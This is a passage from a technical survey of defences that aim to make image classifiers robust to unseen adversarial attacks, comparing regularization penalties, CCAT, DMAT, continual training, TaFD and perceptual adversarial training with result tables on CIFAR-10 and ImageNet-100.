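The printed pseudocode divides both moves by a single m that it never defines, but the two rates are clearly what it means.

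In the published experiments, a fixed AlexNet computes the LPIPS distance d, and the outputs h are the logits of the ResNet-50 being trained. The bound limits each image's distance from the original, so the two images can be up to 2ε from each other. Like Fast-LPA, Fast-LPV has no final projection, so either image can end up outside the bound. PAT-VR at a nominal bound of 0.5 may therefore penalize variation over a somewhat larger set of images.

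Dai and colleagues used λ values of 0.05 and 0.1. At a bound of 0.5, λ = 0.1 raised union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9%, while λ = 0.05 raised it only to 3.7%.

### TRADES and logit pairing

Before VR, TRADES already penalized how much a model's outputs change under attack. Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which splits the error under attack into ordinary error on unaltered images and boundary error. Boundary error comes from images that the model classifies correctly until an attack pushes them over a decision boundary. TRADES trains on unaltered images and adds a penalty for the boundary error. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes this penalty as the largest KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's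 predictions for the original image and for any permitted image.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced ALP, which first runs an ordinary attack that maximizes the classification loss and then penalizes the distance between the logits of the attacked and original images.

Adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR), a later method, is closer to VR. It penalizes the largest distance between the logits of the original image and those of any permitted perturbed version of it. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) proposed ALR in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* for models that developers update as new attacks appear.

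The penalties differ in the earlier example, where the original input has logits (5, 3), the first class is correct, and the permitted versions have logits (4, 4) and (8, 3).

| Penalty | Images it compares | What the search maximizes | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Original and (4, 4) | KL divergence between predictions | 0.43 |
| ALP | Original and (4, 4) | Classification loss | 1.41 |
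| ALR | Original and (8, 3) | Distance between logits | 3.00 |
| VR | (4, 4) and (8, 3) | Distance between logits | 4.12 |

TRADES and ALP both select the version with logits (4, 4), which brings the model close to a mistake. They leave out (8, 3) because it only makes the model more confident in the right answer, while ALR and VR include it. This change cannot fool the model, but it shows that the logits are sensitive to something in the image, and an unseen attack might push them the other way. This may be why VR helps against attacks that the source does not include, though the experiments do not isolate the cause.

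KL divergence is also small between two confident predictions of the same class, even when their logits are far apart. Logits of (20, 0) and (10, 0) both give the first class a probability above 99.99%, so the divergence between the predictions is below 0.001, while the distance between the logits is 10. TRADES and VR are therefore different enough to combine. When Dai and colleagues added VR to TRADES, union accuracy rose in all seven settings they tried, though by less than a tenth of a point in one.

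VR compares two altered images, while ALR compares the original with one altered image, but this difference matters less. The VR distance is at least as large as the ALR distance because the original is itself a permitted image. It is at most twice as large because, by the triangle inequality, two altered images are no further apart than the sum of their distances from the original. Driving either penalty to zero therefore drives the other to zero.

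Measuring from the original image avoids a restriction in the 2022 proof, which requires the target to contain the source and so excludes a model trained on L∞ attacks and tested only on StAdv. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues show that the losses under two attacks differ by at most the loss's Lipschitz constant times the sum of how far each attack can move the logits from their original values, plus a small term for estimating these distances on a finite set of images.

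The new bound covers any two attacks, but it does not remove the need for an expansion function or something like it, because training on the source attack lowers only one of the two distances. For the other, developers have to hope that a model whose logits barely move under the source attack will also be stable under an attack they have never generated.

### Shrinking the logits

A model can have low variation without being robust. Multiplying every logit by 0.2 makes every distance between logits, and therefore the variation, five times smaller. The order of the logits stays the same for every image, attacked or not, so the model makes the same decisions and its true accuracy under any attack is unchanged.

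This is the same reduction that VR produced in the L∞ experiment, from 4.90 to 0.98. Multiplying the logits of the model trained without VR by 0.2 would give it the same variation as the VR model. The bound would predict the same rise in loss for both, 2.38, although the rescaled model would be no more robust than before.

*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) makes a related point about ALP by factoring a shared scale out of all the logits. One effect of the pairing term is to keep the logits small, whether or not they become more stable relative to their size.

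Cross-entropy discourages shrinking the logits during training. As they approach zero, the predicted probabilities become equal and the loss approaches 2.30 for ten classes. But a large enough λ can outweigh this effect. At λ = 0.5, the model trained without VR has an AT-VR objective of 0.93 + 0.5 × 4.90 = 3.38, which is worse than the 2.30 of a useless model with constant logits. The VR model's objective is 1.26 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 1.75, which is better than both, but its higher source loss is consistent with some shrinking of the logits.

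Variation is more informative when compared with the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. If the logits move a distance r, the difference between any two of them changes by at most √2·r. An image with logits (5, 3) has a margin of 2, so an attack must move its logits by at least 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 to produce a tie, and the nearest tie is (4, 4). Multiplying the logits by 0.2 shrinks the margin and the distances by the same factor, so the comparison does not change. If an image's true variation is below its margin divided by √2, no permitted change can alter the decision. A gradient search cannot prove that this condition holds, because it may miss the most distant pair.

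Accuracy under attack is better evidence, since rescaling the logits cannot change its true value. VR raises accuracy on several unseen attacks, so it must do more than shrink the logits. But the attacks have to be strong, because researchers have overestimated the robustness from logit penalties before. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reports that a network trained with ALP had only 0.6% accuracy under the kind of attack it was meant to resist. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) reports that two similar methods, which need less computation than ALP, only made adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find. One of them, logit squeezing, directly penalizes large logits. ALP itself seemed to give some robustness, especially when combined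 with adversarial training, but much less than its developers had claimed.

VR could in principle hide adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks in the same way. To check, Dai and colleagues ran all four AutoAttack attacks on two CIFAR-10 models trained with strong VR, one on L∞ attacks and one on L2 attacks. Square Attack, the only one of the four that uses no gradients, did not lower either model's accuracy below what the other three had reached.

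## Other training methods that aim at unseen attacks

VR searches for the two permitted images whose outputs differ most. Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, had already proposed a similar penalty that compares two random images, so it needs no search. Other researchers have trained classifiers to reject suspicious images, attacked them through an image generator during training, or updated them as new attacks became known. Some of the gains these papers report are on attacks also used in training, so those gains are not evidence of robustness to unseen attacks.

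### Manifold regularization

Jin and Rinard call a classifier stable at an image if it gives the same answer for every image within the bound, whether or not that answer is right. A robust classifier is both stable and right. They therefore train for accuracy only on unaltered images and add penalties for instability.

The name comes from the assumption that natural images fill only a thin part, or manifold, of the space of possible pixel grids. Earlier versions of the method made a function smooth on this manifold by comparing its outputs for neighbouring training examples. CIFAR-10 has too few images for that. Each image has 3,072 values, and classing just 16 of them as high or low gives 65,536 combinations, more than the 50,000 training images.

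Jin and Rinard instead create two neighbours for each image x. They draw a random pattern p in which every value is either +ε or −ε, and form x⁺ = x + p and x⁻ = x − p. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\gamma_I\lVert f(x_i^+)-f(x_i^-)\rVert_2^2+\gamma_H H(x_i^+,x_i^-)\Big]+\gamma_K\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The γ's are coefficients, and the last term is weight decay. The second term penalizes differences between the two outputs. H penalizes differences in the on-off pattern of the ReLUs. A ReLU network is linear wherever this pattern stays the same, so a constant pattern around x makes the network simpler there.

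H uses |tanh(8a) − tanh(8b)|, where a and b are the inputs to the same ReLU for the two images, because counting the switched ReLUs would give no useful gradient. If the input goes from 0.5 to −0.5, the ReLU switches off and the penalty is almost 2. If it goes from 0.5 to 1.5, the change is just as large but the penalty is below 0.001.

Random pairs usually change the output much less than the worst-case pair does. For a linear function with equal weights on all 3,072 values, the typical difference between the two outputs is 1/55 of the largest possible one, because most of the random changes cancel. The penalty can still work, since reducing the typical difference to zero would also reduce the largest one to zero, but a small nonzero penalty does not guarantee that the largest difference is small.

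On CIFAR-10, the main model's accuracy was 70.0% on clean images, 40.5% under PGD with an L∞ bound of 8/255, and 36.9% under a version of AutoAttack. Both penalties contribute, since accuracy under PGD was only 20.1% with the output penalty alone and 24.9% with the ReLU penalty alone. Jin and Rinard also proved that a much smaller network was robust to every L∞ change within the bound on 21.0% of test images.

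Manifold regularization trains on random changes instead of attacks, but these changes have the same size as the L∞ bound in the test, so L2 and Wasserstein attacks are better tests of generalization. Under L2 attacks with a bound of 0.5, the model kept 57.5% accuracy. Jin and Rinard compare this with a figure of below 5% for an L∞-trained model, which they take from another paper. That figure looks far too low, because Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, who proposed ALR, found that an ordinary L∞-trained network kept 59.4% at the same L2 bound. Their network was larger and they used only two of AutoAttack's attacks, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points. Manifold regularization probably transfers to L2 about as well as L∞ training does.

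Jin and Rinard's model kept 66.0% accuracy under Wasserstein attacks, compared with 61% for a model certified against small L∞ changes and 76% for one trained on Wasserstein attacks. The attacks lowered each model's accuracy by only four or five percentage points, so the ranking mostly reflects differences in clean accuracy. Jin and Rinard did not test recolouring or warping, but other researchers have since compared their method with PAT on those attacks.

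### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to be confident in the right answer everywhere within the bound. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) suspect that adversarial training generalizes poorly for this reason, since high confidence can't be extended sensibly to images the model wasn't trained on. Their method, CCAT, trains the model to be less confident the further an altered image is from the original. If this low confidence extends beyond the bound, the model can reject images altered by unseen attacks.

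During training, the attack looks for the L∞ change δ that gives any wrong class the highest probability. The model then learns to predict a mixture of the correct label and a uniform guess over all K classes:

$$\tilde{y}(\delta)=\kappa(\delta)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y)+\big(1-\kappa(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \kappa(\delta)=\Big(1-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\epsilon}\Big)^{10}$$

Here onehot(y) gives the correct class a probability of 1. For an attack whose size is a tenth of the bound, κ is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so with ten classes the target is 41% for the correct class and 6.5% for each other class. At half the bound, κ is about 0.001 and the target is almost uniform. The loss is cross-entropy against these targets for half of each batch, and against the ordinary labels of unaltered images for the other half.

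At test time, the model refuses any image for which its highest class probability is below a threshold τ. Stutz and colleagues set τ so that the model refuses at most 1% of the unaltered images it classifies correctly. They then measure

$$\mathrm{error}(\tau)=\frac{\text{images with an accepted version that the model misclassifies}}{\text{images with any accepted version}}$$

where the versions of an image are all those the attacker may produce, including the original.

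This error is not comparable with the error under attack (one minus accuracy) of a model that must always answer. Suppose a model accepts 100 unaltered images, and an attacker finds a misclassified version of every one, but only 40 of these versions are above the threshold. The error is 40%, but it would be 100% if the model had to answer every time. The other 60 images are not counted as errors because the model rejects their attacked versions, even though it does not classify them correctly. Rejection may be fine if a person can check the image, but not if the attacker only wants to stop the system from working.

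The comparison within the paper is fairer because the other models are also allowed to reject inputs, with thresholds set in the same way. The table gives CIFAR-10 error rates, so lower is better. L1 attacks limit the total size of the changes, and L0 attacks limit the number of pixels changed. A frame attack changes only a three-pixel border, but can change those pixels by any amount.

| Attack and bound | Used in training | Adversarial training | CCAT |
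|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 | Yes | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| L∞, 0.06 | No | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| L2, 2 | No | 98.3% | 52.2% |
| L1, 24 | No | 98.0% | 58.8% |
| L0, 10 | No | 72.3% | 23.0% |
| Frame | No | 79.6% | 66.1% |

CCAT does worse on the attack used in training and on a larger version of it, but much better on the other four. However, the L2 error of 52.2% cannot be right. An L∞ change of 0.03 to a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of at most 0.03 × √3072 ≈ 1.66, so the L2 attacker can make every change the L∞ attacker can. This makes it an unforeseen adversary in the strict sense, and it must fool the model on at least as many images. More images may also have an accepted version, but that could lower the error only from the L∞ figure of 68.4% to about 61%.

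The L2 attacks must therefore have missed changes that would have succeeded. CCAT may still be better than adversarial training against L2, but by less than 40 points rather than the reported 46. The same inconsistency appears on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where CCAT's error is 39.1% under L∞ and 29.0% under L2.

CCAT is also harder to attack thoroughly. On SVHN, the best single attack run produced an error of 23.6%, compared with 39.1% for the worst case over 84 runs of seven attacks. For a model with ordinary adversarial training, the best single run came within four percentage points of the worst case. Stutz and colleagues take CCAT's larger gap as a sign that it is harder to break, but the gap also means that more runs might raise its error further. Their tests include random blur and noise but no adversarial recolouring or warping.

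### Dual manifold adversarial training

A generative model turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. A small change to the code can alter shapes, colours or textures in ways that are hard to describe in terms of pixels, while the image still looks natural. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (Lin, Lau and colleagues, 2020) uses one such model, StyleGAN, to attack a classifier during training.

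Attacking an image this way requires its latent code. For each photograph, a search finds the code whose output is closest to it, measured by LPIPS plus average pixel difference, and the generated image then replaces the photograph. The dataset has 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images in ten broad ImageNet classes.

Dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT) runs two attacks on each image. If g is the generator and w<sub>i</sub> the code of image i, the objective is

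$$\min_\theta\sum_i\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f(g(w_i)+\delta),y_i\big)+\max_{\lVert\nu\rVert_\infty\le\eta}L\big(f(g(w_i+\nu)),y_i\big)\Big]$$

The first attack changes the pixels by up to ε = 4/255, and the second changes the code by up to η = 0.02. Both use five steps of PGD.

Training a ResNet-50 on only pixel attacks or only latent attacks left it vulnerable to the other type. The model trained on pixel attacks had 7.2% accuracy under latent attacks, and the one trained on latent attacks had 0.3% under pixel attacks. DMAT, which trains on both, reached 20.5% under latent attacks and 37.9% under pixel attacks, one percentage point less than training on pixel attacks alone.

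Lin and colleagues then tested the models on seven attacks that none of them had trained on. Most of the attacks come from Kang and colleagues, who optimize fog, snow, stripes (Gabor noise) and other changes to an image so that the classifier misclassifies it.

| Unseen attack | Pixel attacks only | Latent attacks only | DMAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 19.8% | 22.4% | 31.8% |
| Snow | 46.4% | 28.4% | 51.2% |
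| Elastic warp | 50.3% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Gabor noise | 50.4% | 5.2% | 51.6% |
| JPEG | 10.2% | 0.5% | 14.3% |
| L2 | 42.0% | 5.9% | 51.4% |
| L1 | 21.2% | 14.7% | 29.7% |

DMAT has the highest accuracy in every row and averages 6.5 points more than pixel training. Its clean accuracy is also 4.7 points higher (78.0% against 73.3%), which may account for some of the gain, but the gains on fog and L2 are much larger than 4.7 points. Latent training is almost useless against L2 on its own but adds nine points when combined with pixel training.

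Lin and colleagues did not pair the pixel attack with a simpler second attack, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit depends on the latent attack or whether any second attack would help. When they used TRADES for both attacks, adding the latent attack again improved accuracy under fog, JPEG and L2 attacks, but slightly reduced it under snow and Gabor noise.

DMAT also depends on a generator that covers the images the classifier will see. To check this, Lin and colleagues tested the same models on the original photographs. DMAT still gained 13 points on fog and about nine on L2, but lost a point on Gabor noise. The published L1 figures for all four adversarially trained models match those for the generated images to two decimal places, probably because of a copying error, so they are not separate evidence.

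### Updating a model as new attacks appear

Developers can also accept that they will not foresee every attack, and update the model when a new one becomes known. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues call this continual robust training. They first train a model on one known attack for 100 passes through the data, then fine-tune it for ten passes each time they learn of another. Their regularized version adds the ALR penalty at both stages:

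$$\min_h\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\ell\big(h(x_i'),y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{x''\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x'')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big]$$

h gives the logits, C(x<sub>i</sub>) is the set of images that the attack chosen for this training step permits, and x<sub>i</sub>′ is the adversarial example that attack finds. To save time, the search for x″ takes only one gradient step. During fine-tuning, one strategy picks an attack at random for each batch, favouring attacks on which the model's recent loss is highest.

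On CIFAR-10, the researchers introduced L2, StAdv, L∞ and ReColorAdv in that order, so each attack was unseen only until it was introduced. The table omits attacks already used in training and gives results for the random strategy.

| Attacks used so far | Unseen attack | Without ALR | With ALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | StAdv | 2.1% | 48.2% |
| L2 | L∞ | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| L2 | ReColorAdv | 44.9% | 65.5% |
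| L2, StAdv | L∞ | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| L2, StAdv | ReColorAdv | 51.1% | 63.3% |
| L2, StAdv, L∞ | ReColorAdv | 62.5% | 72.2% |

ALR helps in every row, by a large margin against StAdv, and lowers the initial model's clean accuracy by less than two points. But an update can also undo robustness to attacks the model hasn't trained on. Fine-tuning on StAdv roughly halved accuracy under L∞, with or without ALR. The paper's headline gain of 5.5 points in union accuracy comes after the model has trained on all four attacks, so it is not evidence about unseen ones.

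A separate experiment tested L2-trained models on 11 unseen attacks. With a weaker penalty, ALR raised average accuracy from 41.9% to 47.0%. StAdv and ReColorAdv accounted for about 60% of the total gain, and accuracy fell slightly on three of the other attacks. VR also averaged 47.0%. Training with a penalty that compares the original with a randomly perturbed image, without any search, raised the average to 47.6%, but accuracy under the L2 attack used in training fell by more than three points. The higher average supports Jin and Rinard's idea that random changes can be enough to make a model more stable. In fine-tuning, however, random penalties often lowered union accuracy.

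The small differences between these penalties may be due to chance. Both experiments include an L2-trained model without a penalty, apparently with the same settings, yet one scored 44.9% under ReColorAdv and the other 33.7%. A half-point difference between averages is therefore weak evidence that one penalty is better than another, but the gains from ALR on StAdv are much larger than this 11.2-point gap.

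### Threat-aware frequency decoupling

Updating a model is difficult if resistance to one attack reduces resistance to another. Xie, He and Fang (2026) argue in *TaFD* that this conflict is partly unavoidable for pixel noise and colour changes. For small changes, a model's sensitivity to L2 noise is the length of its loss gradient. To resist recolouring, the model needs a gradient with no component in the directions that change colour, but it must still respond to whatever distinguishes the classes.

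In two dimensions, suppose the direction that separates the classes is (3, 4), the first coordinate is a colour change, and the gradient's dot product with (3, 4) must be at least 10. The shortest suitable gradient is (1.2, 1.6), with length 2. If its colour component must be zero, the shortest is (0, 2.5), so ignoring colour makes the model 25% more sensitive to noise. This example shows that ignoring colour can increase sensitivity to noise, but not by how much in a real network. Robustness to noise and robustness to colour changes do not conflict completely, since L∞ training improves robustness to ReColorAdv.

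Threat-aware frequency decoupling (TaFD) gives different attacks separate parts of the network. Pixel noise mostly adds fine detail, which shows up at high spatial frequencies, while recolouring changes broad areas and shows up at low ones. TaFD works as follows:

1. Measure how each training attack distributes its energy across frequencies in brightness and colour.
2. Group attacks with similar profiles into six clusters.
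3. Train a small classifier to recognize which cluster an image belongs to.
4. In selected layers, filter the frequencies with a mask for that cluster and send the result to the cluster's own set of weights.

The network trains on adversarial examples with the sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the image's class and one for its cluster.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34, TaFD averaged 60.2% over two L-p attacks and five colour attacks, compared with 54.7% for a model that minimized the average loss over the same attacks. Both models trained on all seven attacks, so the result is not evidence of generalization to unseen attacks.

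Xie and colleagues also report results on a "broader" set of attacks that adds StAdv and an attack that uses a generative model. These attacks were probably not unseen either. Clean accuracy does not depend on the test attack, yet it differs between the two tests for TaFD (93.7% and 93.5%) and for the averaging model (93.7% and 92.1%). The researchers must therefore have retrained these models, almost certainly on the new set. The two rival methods that do not train on the listed attacks each have the same clean accuracy in both tests.

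The small classifier would have to assign an unseen attack to one of the six existing clusters, and the attack's frequencies might lead it to choose a poor one. The closest evidence comes from a test in which the attacker tried to fool both classifiers at once. L∞ attacks almost always went to the wrong cluster, yet the main classifier's accuracy did not fall. This is mildly encouraging, but Xie and colleagues think pursuing two goals weakened the attack, and they knew every attack type in advance.

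### What each method needs to know in advance

The table compares the five methods as their developers tested them. The last column lists only attacks that played no part in training.

| Method | Knowledge of future attacks | May refuse to answer | Trains on | Unseen attacks in its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold regularization | None | No | Unaltered images and random pairs around them | L2, Wasserstein |
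| CCAT | None | Yes | Unaltered images, and L∞ attacks with softened labels | Larger L∞, L2, L1, L0, frames, random distortions |
| DMAT | None, but needs a suitable image generator | No | L∞ attacks and attacks on latent codes | Fog, snow, elastic warp, Gabor noise, JPEG, L2, L1 |
| Continual training with ALR | None at first, then enough to generate each new attack | No | Attacks known so far, with a penalty on logit changes | Attacks whose turn has not yet come, plus a wider set for the initial model |
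| TaFD | Every attack type it should cover | No | All listed attacks, grouped by frequency | None |

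## Results against unseen recolouring and warping attacks

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) and variation regularization make classifiers more robust to recolouring and warping attacks that they were not trained on. The gains are largest against warping, where training on L∞ or L2 attacks gives little protection. However, PAT models are usually less robust to L∞ attacks than models trained on those attacks.

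### The PAT experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, then attacked every network with L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv. They used AutoAttack for the L∞ and L2 attacks, with respective bounds of 8/255 and 1 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 and 4.71 on ImageNet-100. On both datasets, the bound was 0.05 for StAdv and 0.06 for ReColorAdv.

In the tables, PAT-self is self-bounded PAT, and PAT-AlexNet measures LPIPS with a fixed AlexNet. All figures are percentages. The mean is the plain average of the four attack columns. It replaces the published unseen means, which cover different attacks for different models. Because it includes attacks used in training, it favours PAT's rivals.

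CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 31.9 | 1.0 |
| L∞ with TRADES | 84.9 | 52.5 | 23.3 | 9.2 | 60.6 | 36.4 | 4.6 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 37.2 | 4.0 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
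| All four, random choice | 85.2 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 1.2 | 46.9 | 23.4 | 0.7 |
| All four, average loss | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 41.2 | 14.7 |
| All four, largest loss | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 40.0 | 21.4 |
| Manifold regularization | 72.1 | 36.8 | 43.4 | 28.4 | 63.1 | 42.9 | 21.2 |
| PAT-self | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 45.6 | 21.9 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 48.5 | 27.8 |

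ImageNet-100, where the union also covers the JPEG attack:

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 25.4 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 35.3 | 12.3 |
| StAdv | 77.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 65.3 | 2.9 | 18.0 | 0.6 |
| ReColorAdv | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
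| All attacks, random choice | 78.6 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 24.7 | 0.9 |
| PAT-self | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 32.5 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 41.9 | 25.5 |

Models trained on a single attack usually fail badly against at least one other. For example, the CIFAR-10 model trained on ReColorAdv has 0% accuracy under StAdv. The PAT models do not fail this badly against any of the four attacks. Their lowest accuracy against a single attack is 28.7% on CIFAR-10 and 37.7% on ImageNet-100, and they have the highest union accuracy on both datasets.

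On ImageNet-100, PAT-self has a union accuracy of 32.5%, while the best of the other methods, L2 training, has 12.3%. The L2-trained model's union accuracy cannot exceed its 22.8% accuracy under StAdv, so PAT-self would keep nearly half of its 20-point lead even if the L2-trained model withstood every other attack.

### Recolouring

L∞ training gives some robustness to recolouring, so PAT has less room to improve on it. Under ReColorAdv on CIFAR-10, PAT-self has 71.0% accuracy and the L∞-trained model has 54.5%. TRADES is about ten points below PAT-self.

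PAT-self also does better than the model trained on ReColorAdv, which has 65.0% accuracy. PAT-AlexNet has 64.5% accuracy under StAdv, compared with 53.9% for the StAdv-trained model. Laidlaw and colleagues found this surprising and conjecture that training on a wider range of changes helps a model resist attacks on new images, even against an attack it could have trained on directly.

To test the conjecture, they trained two more models on StAdv and ReColorAdv with double the usual bound, then attacked them at the usual bound:

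| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv, usual bound | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% |
| StAdv, double bound | 83.9% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 76.1% | 13.9% |
| ReColorAdv, usual bound | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% |
| ReColorAdv, double bound | 92.0% | 12.5% | 8.6% | 0.3% | 81.2% |

Each double-bound model beats both versions of PAT by at least ten points against the attack it was trained on. PAT's advantage over specialized training therefore disappears when the specialized training uses a larger bound.

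The results fit the conjecture, but the experiment can't distinguish it from another explanation. The training attacks took ten steps, while StAdv and ReColorAdv took 200 in the tests. A ten-step search may stop well short of the worst warp or recolouring within the bound, and doubling the bound could make up for this.

Doubling the recolouring bound in training does little for robustness to other attacks. The model trained on stronger recolourings still has almost no accuracy under StAdv, and its union accuracy stays at zero. The size of the changes in training therefore cannot fully explain PAT's robustness to several attacks at once, and their variety must matter too.

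On ImageNet-100, PAT-self has 45.1% accuracy under ReColorAdv, only 7.6 points more than L∞ training and far below the 69.3% that training on ReColorAdv itself achieves. One reason may be that PAT-self used a smaller training bound on ImageNet-100 (0.25) than on CIFAR-10 (0.5), while the ReColorAdv bound was the same on both. PAT-self may therefore have trained on weaker recolourings relative to the test, although LPIPS distances on the two datasets are not strictly comparable.

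The ImageNet-100 test is also demanding because ReColorAdv's changes at this bound are more visible than those of the other attacks. A method that trains on changes people hardly notice should not be expected to protect fully against more visible ones.

### Warping

L∞ and L2 training protect much less against StAdv, and PAT improves on them by much more. The table compares PAT-self with the better of ordinary L∞ and L2 adversarial training. Its fifth column gives PAT-self's reduction in error rate under attack, relative to that model.

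| Test | Better of L∞ and L2 training | PAT-self | Gain in points | Fewer errors | Trained on the test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv | 54.5% | 71.0% | 16.5 | 36% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, StAdv | 7.8% | 46.4% | 38.6 | 42% | 53.9% |
| ImageNet-100, ReColorAdv | 37.5% | 45.1% | 7.6 | 12% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet-100, StAdv | 22.8% | 51.3% | 28.5 | 37% | 65.3% |

In percentage points, PAT improves accuracy against warping more than twice as much as against recolouring on CIFAR-10, and almost four times as much on ImageNet-100. This is partly because there was more room to improve against warping. On CIFAR-10, PAT removes a similar share of the errors for both attacks, so the difference between warping and recolouring is clear only on ImageNet-100. There, PAT-self closes about two thirds of the accuracy gap between L2 training and StAdv training under StAdv (warping), but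 only a quarter of the gap between L∞ training and ReColorAdv training under ReColorAdv (recolouring).

Laidlaw and colleagues partly explain the result on warping by comparing which ImageNet-100 images each attack succeeds on. Nearly all the images on which L2 or StAdv succeeded were also vulnerable to LPA, their LPIPS-bounded attack, while L2 and StAdv overlapped only partly. This would be expected if the NPTM contains most of both threat models, but LPA succeeds on almost every image in these tests, so it would overlap with any other attack. The PAT models' accuracy under StAdv is better evidence that LPIPS-bounded training covers warping.

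The two versions of PAT also differ most on warping. Under StAdv, PAT-AlexNet is 18 points ahead of PAT-self on CIFAR-10 but 12 points behind on ImageNet-100. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute PAT-AlexNet's greater robustness on CIFAR-10 to its larger effective training bound. They did not compare effective bounds on ImageNet-100, but PAT-AlexNet's was probably smaller there, because both versions had the same nominal bound and AlexNet distances are about twice as large as ResNet-50 distances. The size of the effective bound may therefore matter more for warping than which network measures distance.

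### Lower accuracy under L∞ and L2 attacks

PAT models are robust to warping and recolouring, but they are usually less accurate under L∞ and L2 attacks than models trained specifically against those attacks. On CIFAR-10, PAT-self has 30.2% accuracy under L∞ attack, compared with 49.0% for L∞ training, and 34.9% under L2 attack, compared with 47.8% for L2 training. PAT-AlexNet does slightly worse than PAT-self on both. Even L2 training, which doesn't use L∞ attacks, gives 39.5% accuracy under L∞ attack, about nine points more than PAT-self.

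The accuracy gaps are smaller on ImageNet-100. Under L∞ attack, the PAT models are about 9 to 11 points behind L∞ training. Under L2 attack, PAT-self is 3 points behind L2 training and PAT-AlexNet matches it.

On ImageNet-100, PAT-AlexNet and the L2-trained model have almost the same clean accuracy (75.7% and 75.3%) and almost the same accuracy under L∞ and L2 attacks. PAT-AlexNet is 16.2 points more accurate under StAdv and 9.6 points more accurate under ReColorAdv. Neither higher clean accuracy nor lower robustness to L∞ and L2 attacks can explain these gains, so this comparison is some of the best evidence for PAT, although it comes from a single pair of models.

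A developer who is confident that attackers will use only L∞ noise would still do better with L∞ training, but PAT makes sense when attackers might use other kinds of attack.

### Training on every attack, and manifold regularization

A developer who can list the likely attacks in advance could train on all of them. On CIFAR-10, training on the largest of the four attacks' losses gives a union accuracy of 21.4%, compared with 21.9% for PAT-self. That difference means little with only one model for each method, but PAT-self's result is more impressive because PAT-self was trained without any of the four attacks.

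Under each attack separately, PAT-self is four to seven points more accurate than the model trained on the largest loss. This lead nearly disappears in union accuracy, which counts only images classified correctly under every attack, because PAT-self's errors under different attacks overlap less. L∞ is the hardest attack for both models. Among the images that PAT-self classifies correctly under L∞ attack, 27% are misclassified under at least one of the other attacks, compared with 17% for the largest-loss model. PAT-AlexNet has a clearer lead, with a union accuracy of 27.8%, but its clean accuracy is 12 points lower than that of the largest-loss model.

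Picking one of the attacks at random for each training step works much worse, with a union accuracy below 1% on both datasets. Laidlaw and colleagues tried only this strategy on ImageNet-100 because the other two required too much compute, so PAT's large lead there is not evidence that it would beat a better form of all-attack training.

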